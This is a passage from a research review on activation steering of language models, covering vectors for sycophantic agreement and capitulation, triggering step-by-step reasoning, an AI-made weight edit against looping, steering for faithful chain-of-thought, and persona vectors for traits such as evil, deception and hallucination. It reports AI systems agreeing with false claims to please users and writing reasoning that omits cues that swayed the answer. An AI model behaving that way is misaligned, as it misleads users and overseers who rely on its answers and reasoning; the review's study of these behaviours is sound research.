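Thus, none of these directions produces sycophancy as a whole. A model steered towards sycophantic agreement endorses more false claims but hardly flatters the user more. Earlier researchers could still steer "sycophancy" with one vector because a difference-in-means vector built from examples of several sycophantic behaviours overlaps with the direction for each one. Such a vector can raise agreement and praise together, but only in a fixed proportion.

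The evidence for separating praise from agreement is stronger than the evidence for separating the two kinds of agreement, although the measure of praise was narrow. The model completed the words "you are" with an adjective, which a classifier then rated. Once the researchers had filtered for known answers, the unsteered model endorsed every true claim (genuine agreement) and almost no false ones (sycophantic agreement). Adding the sycophantic vector therefore could not raise genuine agreement, and subtracting the genuine vector could hardly lower sycophantic agreement. A single vector for agreement in general could have produced both results.

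A harder test, in which agreement could rise or fall, used questions about common misconceptions and did not apply the filter. Qwen3-30B initially agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%. Subtracting the sycophantic vector lowered agreement with misinformation by 4.5 points and with true claims by 0.2. Adding the genuine vector raised agreement with true claims by 2.9 points and with misinformation by 0.9. Each vector mainly changed its own kind of agreement, but the effects were small. In a test with conversations of several turns, the sycophantic vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine vector. The number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 with the sycophantic vector and 0.10 with the genuine one.

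Sycophantic answers may also differ internally in ways that the text barely shows. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted Gemma 2 9B to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A classifier given only the text identified the condition 57.8% of the time, while a simple classifier on the activations was always right from layer 14 onwards. The three conditions shared a dominant direction and differed along weaker ones. For each condition, the researchers took the average change in activation that the prompt caused, kept only the eight main dimensions of that change, and added the result to the model's activations. By their measure, this recovered 98% of the prompt's effect for approval-seeking and 86% for warmth, but only 40% for conflict avoidance. Ablating the same dimensions had less than 7% of the effect of ablating the whole layer. A shared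 direction would explain why one vector can make a model more agreeable without reproducing each style of agreeing.

### Testing both sides of a topic

A vector meant to reduce sycophancy should still let the model agree when the user is right. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this with 25 topics, each with two opposing statements. For example, the user thinks in one conversation that cats are better pets than dogs, and in another that dogs are better than cats. In other pairs, one statement is correct, such as "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round". Buchan prompted Llama 3 8B to act as a friend in a casual chat and say YES or NO before explaining.

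Testing a model on both a statement and its reverse helps to identify sycophancy. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but only 16% of the time with the reverse, so its agreement mostly reflected a stable preference rather than sycophancy. Buchan counted a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Seven topics qualified, and six of them were matters of taste.

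Buchan computed the average activation at layer 8 when the model was about to disagree, minus the average when it was about to agree, and added this vector at several strengths. At twice the vector's original length, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89% from a baseline of 93%, and agreement with correct statements fell by 14% from a baseline of 96%. The 14% figure excludes the claim that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the model accepted only 55% of the time before steering. Including it, agreement across all six topics with a clear scientific answer fell by 20%.

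The loss of agreement on facts appears only when the user says something true, so a test with only the false statements would have missed it. The unsteered model almost never agreed that the Earth is flat or that the moon landing was faked, so its agreement could hardly fall further. The results would have shown a large drop on matters of taste and no change on facts, which would have made the intervention look precise.

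Agreement about facts may have fallen so much less because its log-odds started higher. Buchan rules out a difference in starting rates, since both were above 90%, but similar rates near 100% can correspond to very different log-odds. Suppose the log-odds of agreeing are 3 for a matter of taste and 10 for the shape of the Earth, which correspond to rates of 95% and more than 99.9%. Subtracting 5 from both lowers the first rate to 12% and leaves the second at 99%. The vector could therefore shift the log-odds of both kinds of agreement equally and still change their rates by very different amounts. Buchan found that the lower of a topic's two agreement rates predicted how far steering would move it, with a correlation of 0.84 on 12 new topics, and suggests that this rate may measure how shallow the agreement is.

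Buchan also looked for a difference in the activations. The main dimensions of variation for sycophantic agreement overlapped less with those for factual agreement (0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1) than random divisions of the same data did (0.32). Yet the steering vector lay about equally within both sets of dimensions, which held 31% and 33% of its squared length. Buchan concludes that the model distinguishes the two kinds of agreement in a way that researchers can detect but cannot use through this vector, an example of a more general gap between reading a representation and changing it. The evidence for the internal distinction is weaker than it seems. The two groups covered different topics, such as pets and planets, while each random division mixed them, so some of the difference may come from the topic rather than the kind of agreement.

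Changing the prompt worked better than steering. Without steering, the model agreed with only 5% of the statements about taste under a neutral prompt, and 2% when asked for an expert's honest assessment. It still accepted all the correct factual statements that Buchan tried. Under the casual prompt, steering at a lower strength halved sycophantic agreement and reduced factual agreement only from 100% to 97%. Under the neutral prompt, the same vector reduced factual agreement to 70%, so the side effects of steering can be much larger with one prompt than with another.

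### Why the two studies disagree

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that steering can change sycophantic agreement without changing genuine agreement, while Buchan concludes that it cannot, at least with this kind of vector. The most important difference is how they built the vectors. Buchan subtracted all disagreement from all agreement. In the two-coordinate example, this gives (1, 0.5) − (0, 0.5) = (1, 0). Sycophantic and genuine agreement both have a component of 1 along this vector, so it cannot distinguish them, however well the model itself distinguishes them. Vennemeyer and colleagues included genuine agreement in the examples they subtracted, which gives their vector a nonzero second coordinate.

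Layer 8 is also early, and in the other study the two kinds of agreement had barely separated by then. But using a later layer would not have been enough without a different comparison, because Buchan found the same lack of specificity at layer 16, and steering at layer 24 did almost nothing. The timing of the recordings may matter too. Buchan recorded activations before the model answered, while Vennemeyer and colleagues recorded them after a finished response, so their vector for sycophantic agreement may partly represent that the response contains an error.

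The choice of model explains less, since Vennemeyer and colleagues got selective effects in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Buchan's model. It matters more in combination with the topics. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. The steering vectors for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B but −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, the opinion vector could move sycophancy about opinions over a range of 59 percentage points, while the fact vector could move it over only 19. Buchan's sycophantic topics were mostly opinions and Vennemeyer's were all facts, so in Llama the two studies may have steered different things that they both called sycophancy.

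Buchan's YES-or-NO format could also make separate behaviours look connected, because a vector that favours the word "no" lowers every kind of agreement. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which ranks ten models by how far a user's opinion moves them, gives some support for this concern. Rankings from different families of questions were almost unrelated in general, but the agreement between rankings rose to 0.65 with yes/no answers. It was only 0.34 when the analysis was limited to the wording in which giving in meant saying "yes".

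The results conflict less than the conclusions. Vennemeyer and colleagues call steering at a layer selective if the target behaviour changes by at least three points and at least three times as much as any other behaviour. Buchan's vector would meet this standard, with a ratio of about six to one. But Buchan applies a stricter one, that a vector targeting sycophancy should not reduce correct agreement at all.

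Two other studies gave conflicting results on this stricter standard. The sycophancy vector in the SteerCheck audit mostly helped when the user was wrong and did harm when the user was right, as Buchan would predict. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen 3 32B still answered correctly on eight true and eight false claims when steered away from sycophancy. Eight true claims are too few to settle the matter, because a model with a 14% chance of failing on each would still get all eight right about 30% of the time. Random vectors also lowered sycophancy in that model, so part of the effect may have come from general disturbance to the model.

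### Giving in when the user objects

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that a user's doubt and a user's stated answer influence a model largely through different attention heads. When a user names a wrong answer, a group of early heads carries it to the position just before the model's reply. Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the researchers changed the format or described the answer without naming it. Only four stayed the same when the user merely expressed doubt, for example by asking "Are you sure?", and several of the new heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer. Ablating the heads that carry opinions removed most sycophantic agreement with little loss of accuracy. However, the researchers measured accuracy on prompts without an opinion, which does not show whether the model could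 still benefit from a user's correct opinion.

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (November 2026), Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a single direction behind capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one after the user objects. They tested five Qwen2.5 models and three Llama models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 568 trivia questions. The objections were plain, emotional, or appeals to authority or to other people's views, and each type had five wordings.

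They computed the direction only from questions on which the model gave in to some objections and resisted others. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model resisted from the average when it gave in, then averaged these differences over all the questions. This avoided simply comparing hard questions with easy ones. They scored each direction on questions not used to compute it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To pass, a direction had to reach 0.70, a threshold they set in advance, and beat directions computed from shuffled labels. Only the three largest models had a direction that passed: Qwen 7B (0.778), Qwen 14B (0.720) and Llama 8B (0.710).

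Aamir and Bin Adil then ablated the direction at every layer in three models:

| Model | Direction's score | Capitulation before ablation | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen 7B | 0.778 (passed) | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 (passed) | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

The direction had a demonstrable causal role only in Qwen 7B, where ablating it removed about 27% of capitulation. The researchers did not ablate it in Qwen 14B because they had reached a spending limit. They argue that a direction must be well above the threshold before removing it has an effect, but three models are little evidence for such a rule, and the interval for Qwen 1.5B is wide enough to include an effect as large as Qwen 7B's. Ablating a random direction in Qwen 7B would also have been a closer control than ablating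 a weak direction in another model.

They also did not add the direction, so the study tests whether it is necessary for capitulation but not whether it is sufficient. The ablation test also has no counterpart to Buchan's true statements. After objections, Qwen 7B corrected 19.4% of its wrong answers and abandoned 18.3% of its correct ones. The ablation results cover only questions that the model first answered correctly, so they do not show whether ablation also made it less willing to correct its mistakes.

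Attention heads may offer better control than the residual stream. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) steered selected heads in Llama 3.2 3B and raised its accuracy after an objection from 37.2% to 49.3%. Steering the residual stream raised it only to 39.0%. A prompt to stay truthful did nearly as well as steering the heads, at 48.2%. Aamir and Bin Adil scanned every head in their models and found no sign that heads carried a strong signal where the residual stream had a weak one. The two studies used different questions and recorded activations at different points, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

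### How measurement choices change the result

Aamir and Bin Adil describe five hazards that affected their own results. The first is numerical precision. Running the same model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic changed the verdict on about one conversation in ten, which matters because the main effect is only 4.8 points.

The second is how to define giving in. A model may switch to a wrong answer or withdraw its answer without offering another. In Qwen 1.5B, 15 questions produced a wrong answer only after an emotional objection and 37 only after a plain one, a ratio of 0.41. Counting withdrawals as well raised the ratio to 1.47, which made emotional objections look more effective than plain ones. An objection's wording can also prompt replies that look like withdrawals but only dispute its premise. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends.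 Such replies made up between 50% and 99% of apparent withdrawals, depending on the model.

The fourth hazard is that the software for editing activations made Llama 8B fall into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations, compared with fewer than 1% under ordinary software. The loops were equally common with and without ablation, so they do not bias the comparison, but the model in that experiment was not behaving normally. The last hazard is the choice of statistical threshold. One that worked for a few dozen layers rejected apparently real signals in a search over hundreds of attention heads.

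The authors acknowledge another weakness in the design. They used each type of objection only once per question, so every comparison between giving in and resisting also compared two types of objection. The direction could therefore partly represent the wording of the objection. To check this, they computed a separate direction for each type and found that all were broadly similar, with cosine similarities from 0.10 to 0.50 in Qwen 7B. The direction is therefore unlikely to detect only wording, though wording may still account for part of it.

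## Step-by-step reasoning

The first few words of an answer often determine whether a model refuses or agrees. But solving a mathematics problem takes a series of steps that depend on one another and differ from problem to problem, so no fixed vector could contain them. A vector could still start a procedure the model already has.

Chain-of-thought prompting uses words to start such a procedure. The user adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", and the model writes out its working before it answers. This helps because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and whatever it writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens, 7 of the pens are broken, and the user asks how many work. To answer immediately, the model has to multiply and subtract before it writes anything. If it first writes "3 × 12 = 36", it only has to subtract.

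Prompts that include worked examples might teach the model a method. But "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic, so it more likely switches on an ability the model already has. If so, steering may be able to switch on that ability too.

### One feature at the first token

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, tried this in six chat models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 1,000 training questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with each of two prompts. The direct prompt asked for the answer without explanations, and the step-by-step prompt asked the model to analyse the information and draw intermediate conclusions first. For each prompt, they recorded the average coefficients of SAE entries just before the model wrote its first token. They shortlisted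 the entries whose averages differed most between the two prompts.

An entry could differ between the prompts only because it responds to their wording, so the researchers steered with each shortlisted entry on its own and kept those with a consistently positive effect. They used one entry in each of the two Llama models, five in each Qwen3 model and ten in each Gemma 3 model.

They steered the model by raising the entry's input by a fixed amount, which adds a multiple of the entry's direction to the model's activation at one layer. They did this only for the first generated token, then let the model continue without steering.

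The table gives accuracy on GSM8K test problems, then the recovered share on GSM8K and on a logic task from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) in which the model must work out the order of three objects.

| Model (entries steered) | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Step-by-step prompt | Share, GSM8K | Share, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (1) | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (1) | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 0.85 | −0.07 |
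| Qwen3 0.6B (5) | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% | 1.02 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 4B (5) | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 4B (10) | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 0.94 | – |
| Gemma 3 12B (10) | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 0.71 | 1.05 |

The GSM8K results in the Llama models are remarkable for steering a single entry at a single token. Ten randomly chosen entries in Llama 3.1 8B gave an average accuracy of only 26.1%. The logic task is a better test of generality because the researchers had chosen the entries using GSM8K. On the logic task, steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 50.8% to 61.6%, while the step-by-step prompt raised it to 77.2%. The logic shares for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B mean little, since the prompt improved those models by less than 10 points. Gemma 3 4B has no share because the prompt lowered its accuracy from 59.6% to 50.0%, although steering raised it to 65.6%.

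Steering usually produced much shorter reasoning than the step-by-step prompt did. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B wrote an average of 17 tokens with the direct prompt, 83 when steered and 234 with the step-by-step prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, the averages were 12, 53 and 268. He et al. present this as a gain in efficiency, which is reasonable for GSM8K. On the logic task, the steered Llama 3.1 8B wrote 53 tokens instead of 146 and may have skipped steps it needed.

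The researchers also computed a difference-in-means vector from the two prompts and added it at the first token. With this vector, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.4% on GSM8K, not far below its score with the SAE entry. But on the logic task the model still wrote only three tokens, so the vector did not start any written reasoning. The vector had almost no effect in Qwen3 4B (34.6% on GSM8K) and a small effect in Gemma 3 4B (16.2%). The comparison favours the SAE entries, because the researchers selected them by their effect but tuned only the strength of the difference-in-means vector.

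Raising ten entries at one layer and one token is nearly the same as adding a single vector, because their ten directions sum to one. The change that worked in Gemma 3 was therefore also nearly one direction, but finding it required choosing ten entries.

### Reasoning or permission to explain

The direct prompt is an unusual baseline because it forbids explanations, and chat models usually show their working on word problems unless told not to. Steering may therefore have restored the models' normal behaviour by overriding that instruction. In Qwen3, steering produced written reasoning even though the prompt contained a control tag that turns reasoning off.

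Much of the effect could also come from the first word. In one example from Llama 3.1 8B, the most likely first tokens without steering included "$", "16" and "12". With steering, the most likely was "Let", which often begins an explanation. A useful control would measure the unsteered model's accuracy when it is made to begin with "Let". If accuracy rose just as much, the feature would only be choosing the opening word. The paper by He and colleagues does not report this control, but it cites 2024 work in which Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou brought out step-by-step reasoning by changing only how the program picks tokens.

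The effect of timing fits this explanation. When the researchers delayed steering by even a few tokens, the single entry lost most of its effect, perhaps because the model had already begun to state an answer. Steering with ten entries at once lost its effect more gradually and produced longer answers.

Another experiment suggests that the feature does not simply respond to the style of step-by-step text. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to restate each problem using words such as "First" and "Next", without calculating anything. The feature was less active with this prompt than with the direct prompt, and much more active with prompts to think carefully or to explain the answer. But the restatement prompt also told the model to give its final answer directly, so a feature that represents permission to show working would produce the same pattern.

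Among step-by-step answers to GSM8K problems, the feature's activity was also almost uncorrelated with correctness (−0.02). He and colleagues conclude that the feature signals a mode of answering, but its correlation with the type of prompt was only 0.14. Its peak activity early in the answer averaged 0.10 with the step-by-step prompt (standard deviation 0.41) and 0.01 with the direct one. The large spread suggests that the feature stayed near zero in most step-by-step answers, so the model probably starts reasoning by other means most of the time. The function vectors described earlier also produced the right answers without recreating the model's usual activations.

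### Suppression and short outputs

To test whether the features are necessary, He and colleagues suppressed them in Qwen3 4B while the model followed the step-by-step prompt. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on the logic task, although the answers stayed about the same length. The suppression covered 25 entries in the prompt and throughout the answer, whereas five entries at one token had been enough to start reasoning in the same model.

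Suppression also reduced accuracy below the direct prompt's 34.5% on GSM8K and 83.2% on the logic task. If it had only switched reasoning off, accuracy should have been about the same as with the direct prompt, which suggests that suppression damaged other abilities too. The researchers did not compare it with suppressing 25 random entries, so the result is weak evidence that these features are necessary and no evidence about any single one.

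On GPQA, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, steering brought little or no gain. He and colleagues suggest this is because the questions depend less on multi-step reasoning. A limit on output length is a likelier explanation. The step-by-step prompt reduced accuracy in all six models, and five fell below the 25% expected from guessing. In three models, the step-by-step answers averaged 495, 508 and 510 tokens, and in Qwen3 4B the standard deviation was only 12. A limit of 512 tokens would produce this pattern, and an answer cut off before its conclusion would count as wrong. The paper does not give a limit, and some answers on the logic task were longer than 512 tokens, so any limit must have differed between benchmarks.

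The appendix includes a test with more room for improvement. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, wrote more than 3,500 tokens per GPQA question. Steering raised its accuracy from 34.3% to 41.4%, and the step-by-step prompt raised it to 42.9%, so steering recovered 0.83 of the prompt's gain. Written reasoning can evidently help with GPQA questions, at least in this model.

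A length limit may have affected GSM8K as well. Qwen3 4B's step-by-step answers averaged 421 tokens, and it solved only 61.1% of the grade-school problems. If the limit cut off many answers, this reference accuracy is too low, and the shares near 1 for Qwen3 are too high. The Llama models wrote much shorter answers, so their shares of 0.89 and 0.85 are more reliable.

### Reasoning skills in base models

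Chat models have already seen many worked solutions in training, so it is not surprising that they can reason when steered. A harder case is a base model, which has had only its initial training on large amounts of text. Developers turn base models into "thinking models" by training them further to reason at length. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of the resulting improvement steering could reproduce in nine pairs of base and thinking models:

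1. They used a small SAE to sort the thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, according to the kind of reasoning step each sentence performed.
2. For each category, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to write the token that the thinking model preferred.
3. As the base model wrote an answer, they ran the thinking model on the same text. Where both predicted the same next token, they did nothing. Where the two disagreed, they identified the category from the thinking model's activation and added the matching vector to the base model. A small network set the strength.

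The results depended on how developers had trained the thinking model. For the four models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the average recovered share was 0.76 across three sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, steering raised the base model Qwen2.5-32B's score from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for its thinking counterpart, even though only 11.5% of tokens received a vector. Four other models learned by distillation, imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model, and a ninth learned in both ways. The average share for these five was only 0.11, and the two smallest pairs gained essentially nothing.

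Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the shares for distillation may instead be low because they failed to find the right vectors.

The method's success depended on choosing the right vector and adding it at the right moment. In the two pairs that the researchers examined more closely, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Picking categories at random reduced this to 20–28%. Adding vectors at random positions reduced it to 28% in the larger pair and made the smaller one worse than its base model. Random directions made both worse.

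The thinking model chose which kind of step to take, so the steered base model was not reasoning independently. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the interventions were too sparse to pass on the answers. This is plausible but not certain, because a choice among 15 categories can carry nearly 4 bits of information, and twenty such choices could carry almost 80 bits, more than enough to specify a number. But vectors trained for broad categories would be a poor way to send an answer, so it is more likely that the base model did much of the reasoning itself once it was told which kind of step to take.

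### Single habits and many vectors

Single vectors can control individual reasoning behaviours in a model that already reasons step by step. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), adding or subtracting a vector made distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 more or less likely to backtrack (abandon one approach for another). Another vector changed how much uncertainty they expressed. A constant vector can make a model backtrack more often, but it gives the model no information about whether its current approach has failed.

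A behaviour can also depend on training that a vector does not replace. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a backtracking vector computed from a base model's activations. Adding it to the corresponding reasoning model increased backtracking about as much as a vector computed from the reasoning model itself, so the direction existed before the reasoning training. But neither vector made the base model backtrack. This agrees with the poor results for distilled models in the experiments by Venhoff and colleagues, since the reasoning model here was a distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B.

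Researchers do not always have to choose when to apply steering vectors. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained a constant vector at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and left the model's weights unchanged. They rewarded the model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts agreed on, so they needed no answer key. The model reached 76.67% on MATH-500. The timed vectors of Venhoff and colleagues had raised the same base model from 63.9% to 75.7%, compared with 87.6% for the thinking model. The two studies used different test conditions, so the similar scores are only suggestive. But constant vectors can apparently produce much of the same improvement when researchers use 28 of them, one per layer, rather than a single direction, and the model's own processing determines their effect at each token.

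### GPT-6 Astra's edit against looping

A single direction can also help a model to reason by removing an obstacle. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, often repeats the same lines until it runs out of tokens. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen's mathematics without gradient descent. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. They presented this as a language model editing weights natively. But Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra wrote Python programs and could run Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems.

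Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how the edit works. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. It used the difference between their average activations as a "loop direction", u. Astra then changed the output vectors w of some MLP neurons to

w' = w − α(u·w)u

With α = 1, this is the ablation formula applied to a neuron's output vector instead of an activation. Astra used α = 6, which reverses the component along u and makes it five times as large. For example, a component of 0.2 towards looping becomes −1.0. If the neuron's value at some token is 3, it now adds −3 along u instead of 0.6.

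Astra applied this to 64 neurons in each of two layers. The edit therefore adds a multiple of u to the residual stream at every token, and the multiple depends on how active those neurons are. A rank-1 adapter has the same structure, pairing a detector with a direction. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) so describe the edit as activation steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. They improved it further by training the detector while keeping the direction the same.

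The edit's effect depended on the direction used. On practice problems, removing the loop direction from all neurons in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while a similar edit with a random direction raised it to only 12.5%. With Astra's final choice of neurons and strength, accuracy reached 55%. Barry later matched Astra's results on MATH-500 by editing only eight neurons in each layer.

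A detector may not be necessary for stopping loops. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained a different small edit to the same model and limited its answers to 4,096 tokens. Different versions of the edit raised accuracy from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Much of the edit acted like a constant push in the first three layers, and adding three fixed vectors to the original model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to that push. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% in Syed's reproduction, and combining it with one of Syed's edits at half strength raised this to 62.2%. Small edits could therefore improve accuracy more than Astra's loop direction did alone.

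The starting score of 7.9% also makes the gain look more impressive than it is. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent test in which the original model scored 44–52% with its thinking mode switched off, which is the default setting. With that as the reference condition, the recovered share is between 0.91 and 1.11, so Astra's edit restored roughly the performance that a user could get by changing a setting. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, but that model rarely loops, so there was little to fix, and its mathematics score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Even in Qwen, about a third of the edited model's answers still ran into the token limit.

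### Steering for faithful reasoning

Written reasoning can omit something that influenced the answer. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied this by adding a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a Stanford professor's support for a wrong option. They counted the reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the cue. To make the model mention the cue more often, they added a vector at one layer throughout its answer.

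Steering worked reliably in only one of three models, Gemma 3 12B, and even there the effect depended on the questions. Mentions of the professor cue rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but by only 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Gemma 3 4B barely changed, and Qwen3.5 9B improved only on GPQA, where the effect varied with the type of cue.

The choice of vector made much less difference. In Gemma 3 12B, a vector built with one cue or question set generally worked about as well on another cue or set as a vector built specifically for it. Four ways of building the vector gave gains of 24 to 28 points on MMLU, including one that mentioned no particular cue and only trained the model to begin by considering the hints in the problem. In Qwen3.5 9B, even vectors built from question sets on which steering had no effect worked on GPQA. The uneven results therefore seem to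 depend mainly on the model and the questions, rather than on vectors failing to transfer.

Steering increased mentions of the cue without producing many more wrong answers, which suggests that it did not work mainly by making the model pay more attention to the cue. On MMLU, Gemma 3 12B chose the suggested option 32% of the time before steering and 35% afterwards. Among those answers, the share that did not mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%. Side effects were modest, with accuracy falling by at most 7 points in any setting and incoherent or repetitive reasoning becoming 2 to 3 points more common on average.

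These figures also imply that, of roughly 27 additional mentions of the cue per 100 answers, about 11 were in answers that chose the suggested option and 16 were in answers that did not. Some of those 16 may accurately report that the model considered and rejected the cue, but others may mention a cue that had no influence. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning a cue does not show that the written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer.

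## Character traits and roles

A tendency to invent facts is a general trait, which a model can show on any subject without special knowledge. Marie Curie is a role, and playing her requires knowledge of her life and work, a manner that suits her, and consistency from one answer to the next. Since the model may already have learned the facts about her, a single vector might prompt it to play the role without encoding those facts, just as a vector can start step-by-step reasoning without encoding any arithmetic.

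### From a trait description to a vector

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are difference-in-means vectors that an automated pipeline builds from a written description of a trait. Heyman and Vandeputte used this pipeline in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts). For each trait, the pipeline generates 40 questions, along with five instructions that ask for the trait and five that ask for its opposite. Combining the first 20 questions with the instructions gives 100 prompts for the trait and 100 against it. The model answers each prompt ten times, and the researchers discard answers that judge models rate as incoherent or contrary to the instruction.

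The persona vector is the mean activation for the remaining answers that show the trait minus the mean activation for those that don't. The activations come from one layer and are averaged over all the tokens of each answer.

To test the vector, researchers remove the instructions and steer the model with the vector while it answers the other 20 questions. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherence. A single rating for sycophancy can't distinguish a change in agreement from a change in praise.

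The coherence rating doesn't measure general ability either, because the judge's instructions allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100. A steered model could get worse at arithmetic without losing points, and similar vectors did lower mathematics scores in Raj's experiments.

### Fifty behaviours in one model

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) applied the same approach to 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. For comparison, they prompted both Llama and a more capable OpenAI model with "You are" and a description of the persona. They used 1,000 test prompts per behaviour, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance. The table gives the average trait scores for four of their five groups.

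| Group | Steered Llama | Prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception and hallucination | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate or vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results varied more between individual behaviours. Steering beat prompting by over 60 points on hallucination but trailed it by 40 to 60 points on roles such as Marie Curie or a doctor. In the fifth group, style and formatting, steering worked well for double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than prompting.

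Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but cannot supply knowledge. However, Llama scored 89.1 on public figures when prompted, so it already had most of the knowledge, and the vector failed to bring it out. This may be because of how researchers build the vector, which is by averaging over many answers. Averaging keeps what the answers have in common, such as tone and general subject, and dilutes details that belong to only one. For example, one answer in Curie's voice might mention radium and another her childhood, and both details would be diluted.

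The study doesn't compare these scores with the unsteered model's, so we can't calculate what share of the behaviour steering recovered. If unsteered answers already scored about 50 for public figures, steering added almost nothing.

### Weak prompts and misplaced traits

The 60-point gain on hallucination is hard to interpret because Bas and Novak compared steered Llama with both prompted Llama and a prompted OpenAI model, and they don't specify which comparison produced the figure. If the comparison was with the OpenAI model, part of the gain may be due to differences between the models. If it was with prompted Llama, most of the other misalignment behaviours must have gained little or done worse, because the group's average rose by only 2 points.

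Steering can also beat a prompt because the model resists the prompt. In an extreme case reported in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b would not produce any examples of evil behaviour when the word "evil" appeared in its instructions. Such a prompt is a very weak reference condition. Developers also train models not to invent facts, so a short instruction to invent them may be a weak reference condition too.

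A damaged model can also score highly for hallucination. Across all trials, steering reduced average relevance to 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and coherence to 49.3, compared with about 88. A model that no longer answers the question often writes false statements, which a judge may count as hallucinations. Raj's results for hallucination pointed to the same problem. The steering averages may include steering strengths well above the best one, so a carefully chosen strength might do less harm.

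Even when steering doesn't damage the model's answers, a high average trait score doesn't show that the trait appears on the right questions. Someone who bluffs may invent a date for an obscure battle but will still get their own name right. A constant steering vector pushes equally hard on both questions. Researchers would need to compare steered and prompted answers question by question to find out whether steering reproduces the pattern.

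Zeng and colleagues mapped 53 traits in gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B, and found that steering had the largest effects on traits the models don't normally show. In Qwen, the five largest gains included exaggeration, rudeness and hallucination. Traits useful for tasks, such as resourcefulness, rose by 3.8 points on average, compared with 21.4 for general traits. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because a trait that starts at 90 can gain at most 10 points.

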